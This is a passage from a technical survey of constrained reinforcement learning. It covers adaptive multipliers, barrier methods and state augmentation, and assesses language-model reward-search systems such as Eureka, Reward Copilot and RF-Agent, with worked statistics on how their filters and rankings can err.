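where the probability refers to a step drawn from the agent's experience, with later steps counting for less. In a long episode, Z is about 10 at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. A limit of 1% therefore corresponds to a discounted total of 0.1 in one case and 1 in the other. Dividing by Z removes this dependence, so the designer can choose a rate between 0 and 1 without knowing anything about discounting. For other kinds of cost, a sensible threshold may be much less obvious. Roy and colleagues mention a team that had to train an unconstrained agent first, just to find out what range its costs fell in.

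Indicator costs are also easy to reverse. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a cost for each step on which the agent isn't looking, with a limit of 10% of steps. If the designer gave a bonus for looking instead, the agent could delay reaching the goal to collect more of it. Penalties can encourage an agent to end the episode early, but that does little harm in this game because the agent ends an episode by reaching the goal.

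In practice, the team didn't discount the costs when updating the multipliers. On their smaller map, they averaged each cost over the latest 2,000 steps, so a 1% limit allowed 20 steps in lava. Even if the steps were independent, a true rate of 1% would often be measured as 0.8% or 1.2% by chance, and visits to lava come in runs, which makes the measurement noisier. Larger samples reduce the noise but include more behaviour from older policies. In early tests, updating the multipliers very often with large, partly outdated samples made them overshoot.

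### Keeping the multipliers bounded

A multiplier keeps growing for as long as the agent exceeds its limit. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to comply, the penalties can become so large that each training update changes the policy too much. Roy and colleagues address this by making the weights add up to 1. Each constraint has an adjustable number z_k, and its multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

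where a_0 is a constant. The main reward gets the remaining weight, λ_0 = 1 − Σλ_k. Suppose a_0 is 0 and there is one constraint, with z = 3. The constraint then gets about 95% of the weight and the reward 5%, a ratio of 20 to 1. A larger z would raise this ratio without limit, so the constraint can still dominate, but the total weight stays at 1. One side effect is that no multiplier ever reaches exactly zero, so even a limit that the agent meets easily keeps a little influence.

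They tested this with an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and replaced it with an achievable one after 7.5 million steps, for the last 2.5 million. Without normalisation, the multiplier kept growing, the network that estimates future rewards and costs became very inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed. With normalisation, the multiplier and the estimation error both stayed bounded. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an ever-growing multiplier can warn designers that a constraint is impossible. A designer who normalises has to look for a different sign, such as one constraint holding nearly all the weight for a long time.

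### The bootstrap constraint

Normalisation creates its own problem when there are many constraints. With five constraints at z = 3, the main reward gets only about 1% of the weight, so the agent has almost no incentive to reach the goal. It may settle on a trivial behaviour that satisfies every constraint, and then it can't learn to reach the goal without breaking some of them along the way.

The solution is to make success a constraint too, for example by requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While it falls short, the success multiplier λ_{K+1} rises like any other. Success alone is still a sparse signal, because an untrained agent may hardly ever reach the goal. The main reward gives more guidance, since it includes small amounts for getting closer. Roy and colleagues therefore weight the main reward by whichever is larger, its own weight or the success multiplier:

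$$\tilde\lambda_0 = \max(\lambda_0,\;\lambda_{K+1}).$$

They call this a bootstrap constraint. If all six values of z in the example are 3, λ_0 is about 0.8% and each multiplier is about 16.5%. The constraint raises the main reward's weight from 0.8% to 16.5%, the same as each limit's. Once the agent succeeds often enough and complies with its limits, the multipliers fall and λ_0 again sets the main reward's weight, so training can keep improving that reward.

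### Results on two game maps

On the smaller map, the team first trained agents with one constraint at a time for 3 million steps, with five random seeds per constraint. The agents learned the task within the limit every time, but some constraints slowed them down much more than others. Limiting jumps made little difference, while requiring them to avoid lava made the task considerably harder.

They then imposed all five constraints together for 10 million steps. The agent could spend at most 10% of its time not looking at the marker, at most 40% off the ground, and at most 1% each in lava, over the speed limit and low on energy.

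| Training method | Five limits | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | broken | learned very quickly |
| Five constraints | met | not learned |
| Five constraints and a success constraint | met | learned |
| Five constraints and a bootstrap constraint | met | learned much faster |

Adjustable weights alone weren't enough here. The agent trained with only the five constraints satisfied them but was useless as a game character. It reached the goal only when the designer also made that a requirement.

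The larger map was about 30,000 times the size of the agent and had multi-storey buildings, tunnels and 50 pads that threw the agent into the air. The required success rate was lower than before, at 80%, but the lava limit was stricter, at 0.1%. Training used four constraints and a bootstrap constraint, and took up to 50 million steps. The agent learned to reach its goal within the limits.

According to Ubisoft's account, this worked without any change to the multiplier settings, but Roy and colleagues list different settings for the two maps. The step size was 0.03 every 2,000 steps on the small map and 0.00005 at every step on the large one. Spread over 2,000 steps, 0.03 is 0.000015 per step, so the multipliers could move roughly three times as fast on the large map. The result still stands, but it isn't evidence that one set of step sizes works everywhere.

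Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that training takes longer with this method because the weights have to adapt as well as the policy, and that some aspects of behaviour are hard to express as indicators. In his experience, the method more than makes up for this by saving several rounds of redesigning the reward, and he recommends constraints as the default. The experiments didn't measure designers' time, so this is a practitioner's judgement.

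### From three reward terms to none

Robotics researchers tried constraints for a similar reason. Controllers for legged robots often needed ten or more reward terms, and finding the right weights could take months. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept only three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned everything else into constraints, including limits on joint angles, motor speeds, body contact with the ground, foot slip and step timing.

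Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot. Many of the limits have physical units, and software can read some of them from a robot's description file. A limit such as "stay within the motor's rated speed" applies to different robots even though they may need different weights. The team adjusted only one reward coefficient between robots, the one for torque, starting from a value scaled to the robot's mass.

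They used a logarithmic barrier instead of Lagrange multipliers. The learner maximises

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big),$$

where t controls how steep the barrier is. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches its limit. This also sets a weight automatically, because the slope of each term is 1 divided by t times the slack. At t = 10, a constraint has an effective weight of 0.2 when the slack is 0.5, and 10 when the slack is 0.01.

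The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is over its limit, as an untrained policy usually is. Kim and colleagues therefore use a temporary limit, which is the larger of the final limit d_k and the current cost plus a margin αd_k. With a final limit of 1, a current cost of 6 and α = 0.5, the temporary limit is 6.5. If the cost falls to 3, the temporary limit falls to 3.5, and it reaches 1 once the cost is 0.5 or less.

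Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and set the main reward to zero. Only the multipliers and constraints remain:

$$\sum_{m} \lambda_m\, J_{g_m}(\pi).$$

Each g_m is a margin, and a policy meets the corresponding requirement when J_{g_m}(π), the margin's expected discounted total, is at least zero. The agent only has to satisfy these requirements and has no separate reward to maximise. All the multipliers start at zero, so it has nothing to learn from until the first violations raise them. If they all returned to zero later, the constraints would stop influencing the policy until it violated one again.

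The team offers four templates for constraints. The designer can limit either the probability of an event or the average of a measured value, and can apply the limit either at one step or over the whole episode. These choices make it easy to avoid constraining the agent where its behaviour doesn't matter. For example, if a robot has to stand up, the designer can constrain its final pose but not the movements it uses to get there.

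The team tested this on Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic, wheeled legs, which had to reach an upright pose from random starting positions. At the final step, each hip angle had to be within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee position within 1 millimetre. They trained one policy using only these limits and a ban on falling, and five others using hand-written rewards. Each reward combined a penalty of 1 for falling with a different formula for closeness to the upright pose. The constrained policy stood up, and none of the other five reached the target pose.

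Ishihara and colleagues don't rule out that some reward could work. Their comparison also favoured the constraints in one respect, because the constraints had 12 separate pose limits, each with its own multiplier, while the rewards combined all the joint positions and velocities into a single distance. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of adjusting the weights from the benefit of having more of them.

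They then added the other limits one at a time and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Limits used | Pose score (best is 1) | Body touching the floor | Fastest leg swing (rad/s) | Final roll and pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 3.9° and 5.7° |
| Adding body contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 | 6.9° and 3.8° |
| Adding leg swing | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 | 3.8° and 4.7° |
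| Adding tilt | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.06° and 0.06° |

Each new limit improved the quantity it covered and slightly lowered the pose score. Without a limit on leg swing, the ban on body contact led to a policy that swung its legs almost three times as fast. When the policy was trained with all the limits, its body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. The multipliers for pose, body contact and leg swing rose gradually over training, which happens only while the policy is breaking those limits. With automatic weights, the designer doesn't have to choose the trade-offs, but someone still has to measure the final policy against the specification.

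That policy nevertheless got the real robot to stand up from all 19 poses tested, without further training. The learning algorithm also mattered. Two learners based on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, learned to stand up, but PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained method, did not. PPO-Lagrangian also failed to balance a simple pendulum when the limit applied only at the final step. Ishihara and colleagues don't expect their approach to suit pure maximisation tasks, such as walking as fast as possible, and suggest combining constraints with a reward for those.

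### Why the last policy can miss the threshold

The policy at the end of training may break a limit even if the multiplier updates work perfectly. Suppose the lava agent has two routes that take equally long. On the shortcut it spends 6% of its steps in lava, and on the detour it spends none but earns less. The shortcut is the better choice until the multiplier passes a critical value, after which the detour is better.

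With a step size of 10, each update after a shortcut raises the multiplier by 0.5, and each update after a detour lowers it by 0.1. In the long run, the agent therefore takes the detour about five times for every shortcut, and its time in lava averages 1%. But neither route has a rate of 1%. If training stops while the agent is taking the shortcut, the final policy has six times the permitted rate. If it stops while the agent is taking the detour, the policy complies but gives up some reward unnecessarily.

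The best feasible policy takes the shortcut one time in six. At the critical multiplier, that policy earns the same weighted reward as always taking the shortcut or always taking the detour, so maximising the weighted reward does not favour it. The same tie occurs in Szepesvári's two-state example.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain how this fits with the theory in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. For constrained MDPs in general, some set of multipliers gives the correct value for the best feasible return, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy. Every optimal policy maximises the weighted reward at those multipliers, but other policies may too, including infeasible ones. Knowing the multipliers therefore doesn't always identify the right policy. Maximising the weighted reward is an unconstrained problem, so it always has a deterministic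 solution. When only a random policy can solve the constrained problem, a deterministic policy must tie with it on weighted reward.

Their example is a monitoring task with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0, the agent must move to R1 or R2. From either of those, it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much as possible in R0. Choosing every move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But if both multipliers are below 1, the best response is to return to R0 every second step, which is as often as possible. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best response is to stay forever in the place it applies to.

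In a run of 1,000 rounds of ten steps each, the policy kept switching between these extremes. The agent spent a third of the whole run in R1, matching the optimal policy's average, though it never spent exactly a third of any single round there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, and a few technical conditions hold, the agent's long-run average satisfies the constraints with probability 1. Its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of behaviour while the multipliers keep changing, not to any single policy taken from it.

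### Averaging policies or giving them the multipliers

One remedy is to save the policies from many updates and choose one at random at the start of each episode. In the lava example, the agent would take the shortcut in about one episode in six and the detour in the rest, which meets the average limit. The shortcut episodes would still spend 6% of their steps in lava, so the remedy doesn't help if the limit has to hold in every episode.

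Storing the policies is also difficult, because each one may be a large neural network. Averaging the networks' parameters would save space, but the result generally wouldn't behave like an average of the policies. For example, averaging one network that steers left around an obstacle with one that steers right could produce a network that drives straight into it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the multipliers to the policy as an extra input. During training, the agent sees many combinations of states and multipliers and learns the best response to each. After training, its parameters stay fixed, but the multiplier updates continue while it acts. Each multiplier in effect records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, so if the monitoring agent has spent too little time in R1, the multiplier for R1 rises and the agent goes there.

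This also avoids relearning the same behaviour each time the multipliers change. When the team trained the monitoring agent with ordinary alternating updates, the policy took about 8,000 rounds to switch behaviours after the multiplier passed its critical value. An agent that already knows both behaviours can switch immediately.

They also tried the approach on a larger task, where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. As before, the agent only had to meet these requirements, with no other reward to maximise. It met all four in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. However, the deployed system has to keep measuring how well it is meeting the requirements, and the guarantee applies only to long-run averages, so a short run may end while the agent is still behind on one of them.

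*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a record of past constraint performance to the state, but as a running total instead of a multiplier. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues used a similar total and aimed to satisfy the constraint in practically every run by giving a reward of minus infinity once the agent had exceeded the limit. The 2026 method adjusts the reward at each step by the change in a function of the total. This adjustment stays bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and constraint violation.

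If the designer doesn't need the best feasible policy, it may be enough to test the saved policies and keep one that passes. In the lava example, the detour would pass. But in the three-place monitoring task, a deterministic policy based only on the current place always makes the same choice at R0, so in the long run it spends time in at most one of R1 and R2. If the saved policies are all of this kind, none will pass.

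## Filtering and ranking candidate reward functions

Testing several policies and keeping one that passes also works when each policy comes from a different reward function. In automated reward search, a language model writes a batch of candidate rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and a test compares the policies. The winning reward and its results go into the next prompt, and the model writes another batch. The test can include the thresholds, so the learning algorithm doesn't have to handle them.

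### Eureka: search with a fitness function

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to search for reward functions, and most later systems build on this search. The model receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the states and actions, and returns 16 reward functions. Some may not run, but even if half of all attempts crashed, all 16 would crash only once in 65,536 batches.

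Eureka trains a policy on each reward that runs, scores the policy with a fitness function F, and keeps the reward with the highest score. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations on that reward. Eureka ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so a single task could take up to 400 training runs.

A fitness score doesn't show why a reward worked or failed. Ma and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4 to write each reward as separate terms, and their software records each term's value at intervals during training. If the term for smooth movement, for example, stays flat while the others rise, the learner is making no progress on it, and GPT-4 can rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.

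Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%). According to the paper's abstract, Eureka "outperforms" the experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure appears to include ties.

All 29 tasks came with a fitness function, but a designer with a new task has to write one. Tandon and colleagues complained that this can be as hard as writing the reward. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call it a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

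This is too strong as a general claim, because a fitness function only has to detect success, not guide learning towards it. On 20 of Eureka's tasks, F is an easily written check of whether the robot succeeded. The objection is stronger for tasks like driving well or running a database, where someone has to weigh several aspects of success against each other.

### How Reward Copilot filters and ranks

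Tandon and colleagues replace the fitness function with the client's specification. Their system, Reward Copilot, repeats six steps:

1. A language model writes ten candidate rewards from a task description and the environment's code.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
3. Software measures the specification's metrics during training. A policy scores 1 when it violates nothing and 0 otherwise.
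4. Candidates with an average score above 0.70 stay in, and the rest drop out.
5. The remaining candidates play a round-robin tournament, in which each one meets every other. The candidate with the most wins is the best of the round.
6. The winning reward goes into the next prompt, along with a record of how its terms changed during training.

Each match in the tournament first compares two policies on the metric the client ranked most important. If one policy is better by at least n%, it wins. Otherwise the comparison moves to the next metric, and so on down the list. The client has to rank the metrics but doesn't have to weight them.

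Measuring compliance during training saves the client from deploying ten policies on a real system just to test them, but a score averaged over the whole of training doesn't show how well the finished policy complies. A policy that violates the specification in the first 40% of evaluations and never again scores 0.60 and is filtered out, even though the finished policy is perfect. A policy that complies three times in four throughout training scores 0.75 and is kept. Favouring early compliance in this way makes sense where breaches during training do damage.

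The cut-off is also slightly ambiguous. One passage of the paper requires policies to have a score "exceeding" 0.70, while another treats 0.70 as the minimum. With ten evaluations, a candidate needs eight passes under the first wording and seven under the second.

### The CartPole and Redis results

Tandon and colleagues tested Reward Copilot on CartPole and the Redis database. In the Redis task, the agent adjusts four settings, including the memory limit, to process a standard benchmark workload as quickly as possible. The specification's only requirement is a mean throughput of at least 9,500 requests per second.

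They compared the resulting rewards with Eureka's and with human-designed ones over 100 evaluation runs. The human-designed reward was the usual +1 per step for CartPole and a weighted sum of latency and throughput for Redis. They report that Reward Copilot did about as well as Eureka on a common fitness function, although only Eureka could use a fitness function during its search. Reward Copilot's policies also met the specification significantly more often. The paper shows these comparisons in bar charts without stating the values.

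The difference in satisfaction rates is hard to interpret because only Reward Copilot used the specification to choose its rewards. A fairer comparison would give Eureka the satisfaction rate as its fitness function, so that the two methods would differ mainly in how they rank the candidates that pass. The Redis task can't show whether the ranking helps, because it has a single metric and ranking just means choosing the highest throughput. This leaves CartPole as the only test of the full method.

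This is a workshop paper, and its checklist describes the results as preliminary and says that the work includes no theory. The paper calls the "feasibility certificate" in its abstract informal, and the term means that a policy scored above 0.70 in a set of evaluations. The paper also calls the policies Pareto-optimal, which would mean that no other policy is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. It doesn't prove this, and a tournament between ten candidates can't rule out a better policy outside the ten.

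The two reward functions printed in the paper contain almost nothing from the specification. The CartPole reward is

$$e^{-\theta^2/10} - 0.1\,|x| + b,$$

where θ is the pole's angle in radians, x is the cart's position, and b is 0.1 whenever θ is below 0.2095. An upright pole earns 1 from the first term. A pole at 12°, where the episode ends, earns 0.996, so the term for the angle hardly depends on the angle. The bonus b applies at practically every step as well. The reward therefore comes to about 1.1 per step, minus a tenth of the distance from the centre.

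A cart that is 0.3 units off-centre on average, six times the specification's limit of 0.05, loses only 15 points out of about 550 over 500 steps, which is less than 3%. The limits of 0.85, 0.03 and 0.05 do not appear in the code.

The Redis reward is the throughput divided by 100, minus the number of error replies. It doesn't include the figure of 9,500, and the specification doesn't mention errors. The language model wrote the reward so that one error reply cancels out 100 requests per second, which is a fixed weight like any other. In both tasks, then, the filter enforces the specification by checking whether the learner found a compliant policy.

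### How often the filter gets it wrong

A filter based on a few episodes will sometimes pass a bad policy. Suppose that a policy complies with the specification in a share p of episodes, that episodes are independent, and that the filter requires at least eight passes out of ten. The chance of getting through is

$$\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{10-j}.$$

The last column below gives the same calculation for 100 episodes, where a score above 0.70 means at least 71 passes.

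| True compliance rate | Passes a 10-episode check | Passes a 100-episode check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | almost never |
| 60% | 17% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 38% | 46% |
| 80% | 68% | 99% |
| 90% | 93% | almost always |

A single policy with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of slipping through the shorter check. But Reward Copilot tests ten candidates per round. If all ten comply 60% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is

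$$1-(1-0.167)^{10} \approx 0.84.$$

With 100 episodes per candidate, this falls to about 14%, but more rounds raise it again. After five rounds of ten such candidates, the shorter check would almost certainly pass at least one, and the longer check would do so about half the time.

When the search keeps a candidate that passed the ten-episode check by luck, the candidate's score overstates how often it complies. Any candidate that passes has a measured rate of at least 80%, so a client would see that score even for a policy that complies 60% of the time.

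The errors also depend on how common good candidates are. Suppose one candidate in ten complies 90% of the time and the other nine comply 60% of the time. On average, the ten-episode check passes 0.93 good candidates and 1.5 bad ones per round, so most of the policies that reach the tournament are bad.

Retesting the survivors on fresh episodes remedies this with little extra testing. Among ten candidates with a true rate of 60%, an average of 1.7 pass the short check. Giving only those another 100 episodes brings the total to about 270, compared with 1,000 for testing all ten on 100 episodes each, and the chance that any bad candidate passes both checks is about 2.5%. The drawback is that the short check also rejects 32% of the policies that comply 80% of the time, without a retest.

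A stricter cut-off also helps. To be 95% confident that one policy's true pass rate is above 70%, an evaluator needs 10 passes out of 10, or 78 out of 100. The 0.70 cut-off gives much less assurance, since a policy with a true pass rate of exactly 70% passes the 100-trial check nearly half the time.

These calculations apply to one trained policy, not to the reward that produced it. Retraining on the same reward with a different random seed can produce a policy that behaves quite differently, so anyone who plans to reuse a reward has to train several policies on it and test each one.

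### When the ranking goes in a circle

The tournament also has a problem, illustrated here with three invented policies that all passed the filter. Higher is better on both metrics, and the margin is 5%.

| Policy | Most important metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 96 | 110 |
| C | 92 | 120 |

A leads B by only 4.2% on the most important metric, so the second metric decides the match, and B wins by 10%. B leads C by only 4.3% on the most important metric, so the second metric decides again, and C wins by 9%. But A leads C by 8.7% on the most important metric, which is enough to decide the match. B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so each has one win.

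The circle arises because the margin ignores each small difference, but the differences add up. Tandon and colleagues' pseudocode has no tie-break for this case, and no rule for deciding a match between two policies that are within the margin on every metric. In most programming languages, the easiest way to find a maximum returns the first of any tied items, so the winner might depend on the order in which the language model wrote the candidates.

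Adding a candidate that doesn't win can decide which other candidate does. Suppose policy D scores 96 on the first metric and 106 on the second. D beats A on the second metric, is too close to B for either to win, and loses to C. C now has two wins and the other policies have one each, so C wins the tournament despite having the lowest score on the metric the client cares about most.

Percentages also work badly for comparing quantities that should be close to zero. If one cart has an average displacement of 0.001 units and another has 0.002, the first is 50% better, although both are far inside the limit of 0.05. With a margin defined as a share of the limit, such as 5% of 0.05, the two would count as equal.

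The system can avoid the circle by comparing all the candidates at once instead of in pairs. It can find the best value on the most important metric, keep every policy within 5% of it, and choose among those on the second metric. With A, B and C, the best value is 100, which leaves A and B, and B is better on the second metric. This rule still ignores small differences on the most important metric, but only once, so they can't add up. Whether the system keeps a policy after the first step still depends on the best candidate's value on that metric.

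If X is at least as good as Y on every metric, Y can't finish ahead of X in the tournament, because X never loses to Y and beats every policy that Y beats. The two can tie in the ranking when the gaps between them are all within the margin.

### Deb's rules, and what to do when nothing passes

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation had to compare candidates under constraints long before language models wrote rewards. Their genetic algorithms keep a population of solutions and repeatedly pick two at random, using the better one to produce new solutions. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, which a journal published in 2000, decides each comparison with three rules:

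1. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two feasible solutions, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Between two infeasible solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

Deb wanted to avoid penalty weights. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm designed a welded beam to minimise cost under five constraints, with a weighted penalty for violations. With a weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With larger weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but most ended up more than 50% above the best known cost, because the first feasible design in a population had such an advantage that its descendants soon replaced the others.

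The three rules need no weight between the objective and the violations, because they never compare one with the other. For a problem where lower is better, Deb writes them as a single function:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is feasible} \\ f_{\max} + \text{total violation of } x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here f is the objective and f_max is its value for the worst feasible solution in the population, so every infeasible solution scores worse than every feasible one. If no solution is feasible, f_max is 0 and the score depends only on the violations. Since each solution gets a single number, the ranking can't contain cycles.

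Reward Copilot's filter applies the first rule and its tournament replaces the second, but it has no equivalent of the third. *Constraint-Handling*, a set of university lecture notes, calls the filter's kind of outright rejection the "death penalty" and describes it as probably the easiest way to handle constraints. The algorithm keeps generating solutions until one is feasible.

That takes a lot of compute when each attempt means training a policy. If every candidate has a 10% chance of passing, all ten fail in about 35% of rounds. The paper gives no procedure for such a round. There is no reward to improve, and the language model has no new information for the next round.

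Following Deb's third rule, the system can instead put the candidate with the smallest total violation into the next prompt and list how far it missed each limit. For example, two CartPole policies might both fail every episode and so have a pass/fail score of 0. One balances for 400 steps with a displacement of 0.06, so it is 6% short on time and 20% over on displacement, a total violation of 26%. The other balances for 340 steps, which is 20% short on time, but meets both other limits. Its total violation is only 20%, so it is the better starting point.

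Dividing each violation by its limit is a choice of weights, as with the capped circuit scores. Deb also normalises the constraints so that none dominates the total. These weights affect only how failures rank against each other.

In its first phase, the algorithm in *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) ignores the objective and only tries to reduce constraint violations until it finds a feasible solution. A reward search could do the same by leaving performance out of the prompts until a candidate meets the specification.

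Giving feasibility absolute priority is risky when the test is noisy. With ten episodes, a mediocre policy that passes eight ranks above an excellent one that passes seven, and the next batch of rewards all descend from the mediocre policy's reward. One lucky or unlucky episode can decide the direction of the search. Keeping several promising rewards reduces this risk, even if some haven't passed yet.

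### People and vision models as judges

Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka wastes effort by discarding every reward except the best, and that it may settle too early on one line of development. Their system, REvolve, instead keeps a population of rewards divided into several groups. GPT-4 creates each new reward by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two, and the new reward joins its group if its score is at least the group's average.

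Human evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, pick the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work. An Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players, turns these choices into one score per policy. If evaluators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the three policies would get about the same score instead of an arbitrary ranking. Hazra and colleagues used this approach for simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, and report that it did better than other leading methods, including Eureka.

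A pairwise comparison shows which of two policies is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If both videos show a car clipping the kerb, an evaluator can still prefer one. REvolve partly addresses this by stopping the search when a reward's score reaches the level of human driving, which serves as a pass mark.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* replaces most of the human judging with a vision-language model, which can interpret text and video. The task was to win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, a preliminary filter kept five, and GPT-4.1 compared every pair of the five trained policies. A person then commented on the winning policy, and the comments were used in the next prompt.

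The model's preferences agreed with those of people who knew the game 74% of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other (79%). The model relied heavily on numerical driving data, and agreement fell to 63% when it had only video.

The final evaluation limited how long an agent could spend touching other cars and how long it could spend off the course. The team trained five copies of GT Sophy, an expert-designed agent that races better than top human players, and set each limit at the longest time any copy recorded. Any agent that exceeded the limits counted as finishing last.

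| Version of the search | Agents within the limits | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewards trained per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five rewards trained per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

None of these searches used the limits to choose its rewards. Agents from searches with human comments stayed within the limits anyway, but most agents from searches without them did not. A person watching the winning agent can object that it still hits other cars, whereas pairwise comparison only shows that it was the best of five. A cut-off on collision time during the search might have rejected the bad agents without human help, but the paper didn't test this.

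### Metrics written by a language model

A language model can also write the metrics used to rank candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that receives only a written description of the robot and the task. It creates three analysers. For each one, the language model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a metric, and writes code to compute it and rank the candidates. The analysers then vote on the best reward function in each round.

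Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. They trained new policies on each final reward with four random seeds that the search hadn't used. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the best of the ten runs and the second is the average.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
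| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Robot arm, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

The best LEARN-Opt run beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, but the average LEARN-Opt run and the average Eureka run were both worse than the original on all five. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a designer needs many runs to find a good reward. However, they picked the best of the ten runs using their own hand-written measures, shown in the table. A designer without such measures would have ten rewards and no reliable way to tell which one was good.

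Hand-written metrics also helped during the search. When Cardenoso and Caarls gave them to LEARN-Opt, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the original reward, and the average quadcopter error fell from 0.75 to 0.46. But in a separate test on 150 sets of results, the system's choice matched the hand-written measure less often as the model generated more metrics of its own.

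LEARN-Opt's rewards tended to do better on the random seed used in the search than on new ones. The average drawer result was 0.36 on the original seed and 0.15 on the others. This matters to someone who wants to reuse the reward, but not to someone who only wants the one trained policy.

### Better search with the same score

Other work keeps the fitness function and improves the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges reward functions in a tree, where each is a modified version of the one above it. It chooses which one to develop next using Monte Carlo tree search, which balances high-scoring branches against rarely tried ones. The language model can change a reward's structure or weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, review the whole path that led to a reward, or deliberately try something different.

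RF-Agent was compared with Eureka and an automatic version of REvolve without the human evaluators, with 80 rewards allowed per task. The results below are averaged over seven tasks and scaled so that 0 matches training directly on the evaluation score and 1 matches training on the human-written reward.

| Language model | Eureka | REvolve, automatic | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
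| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |

One task, opening a cabinet, has a very large effect on these averages. Its human-written reward scores 0.11 and training on the evaluation score gives 0.04, so the scale divides every result on that task by the gap of 0.07. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent's raw score of 0.79 becomes 10.7. Without the cabinet, the GPT-4o averages are much closer, at about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka. RF-Agent keeps a larger lead with the weaker model, at about 1.25 against 0.83.

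Without human evaluators, REvolve's population of reward functions made little difference. Gao and colleagues found that RF-Agent generally did better than both other methods on ten harder two-handed tasks, where each method could try 512 reward functions. But RF-Agent relies on the evaluation score, so any flaws in that score carry over to its results.

### Judging a reward before training

Training is the expensive part of all these searches. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the number of training runs, and a full GT Sophy agent takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The preliminary filter in the Gran Turismo system was an attempt to discard bad rewards earlier. It applies each new reward to recordings of earlier policies and checks whether the reward prefers the same recordings as the vision-language model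 did. If the two agree on P of N pairs, the reward scores

$$\sigma = \frac{2P-N}{N},$$

which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for complete disagreement. A reward that agrees on 30 of 40 pairs scores 0.5.

When the team tested the filter afterwards, it needed about 100 comparisons to predict which trained policies the model would prefer. Each search collected only 40, ten in each of four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little to the racing results.

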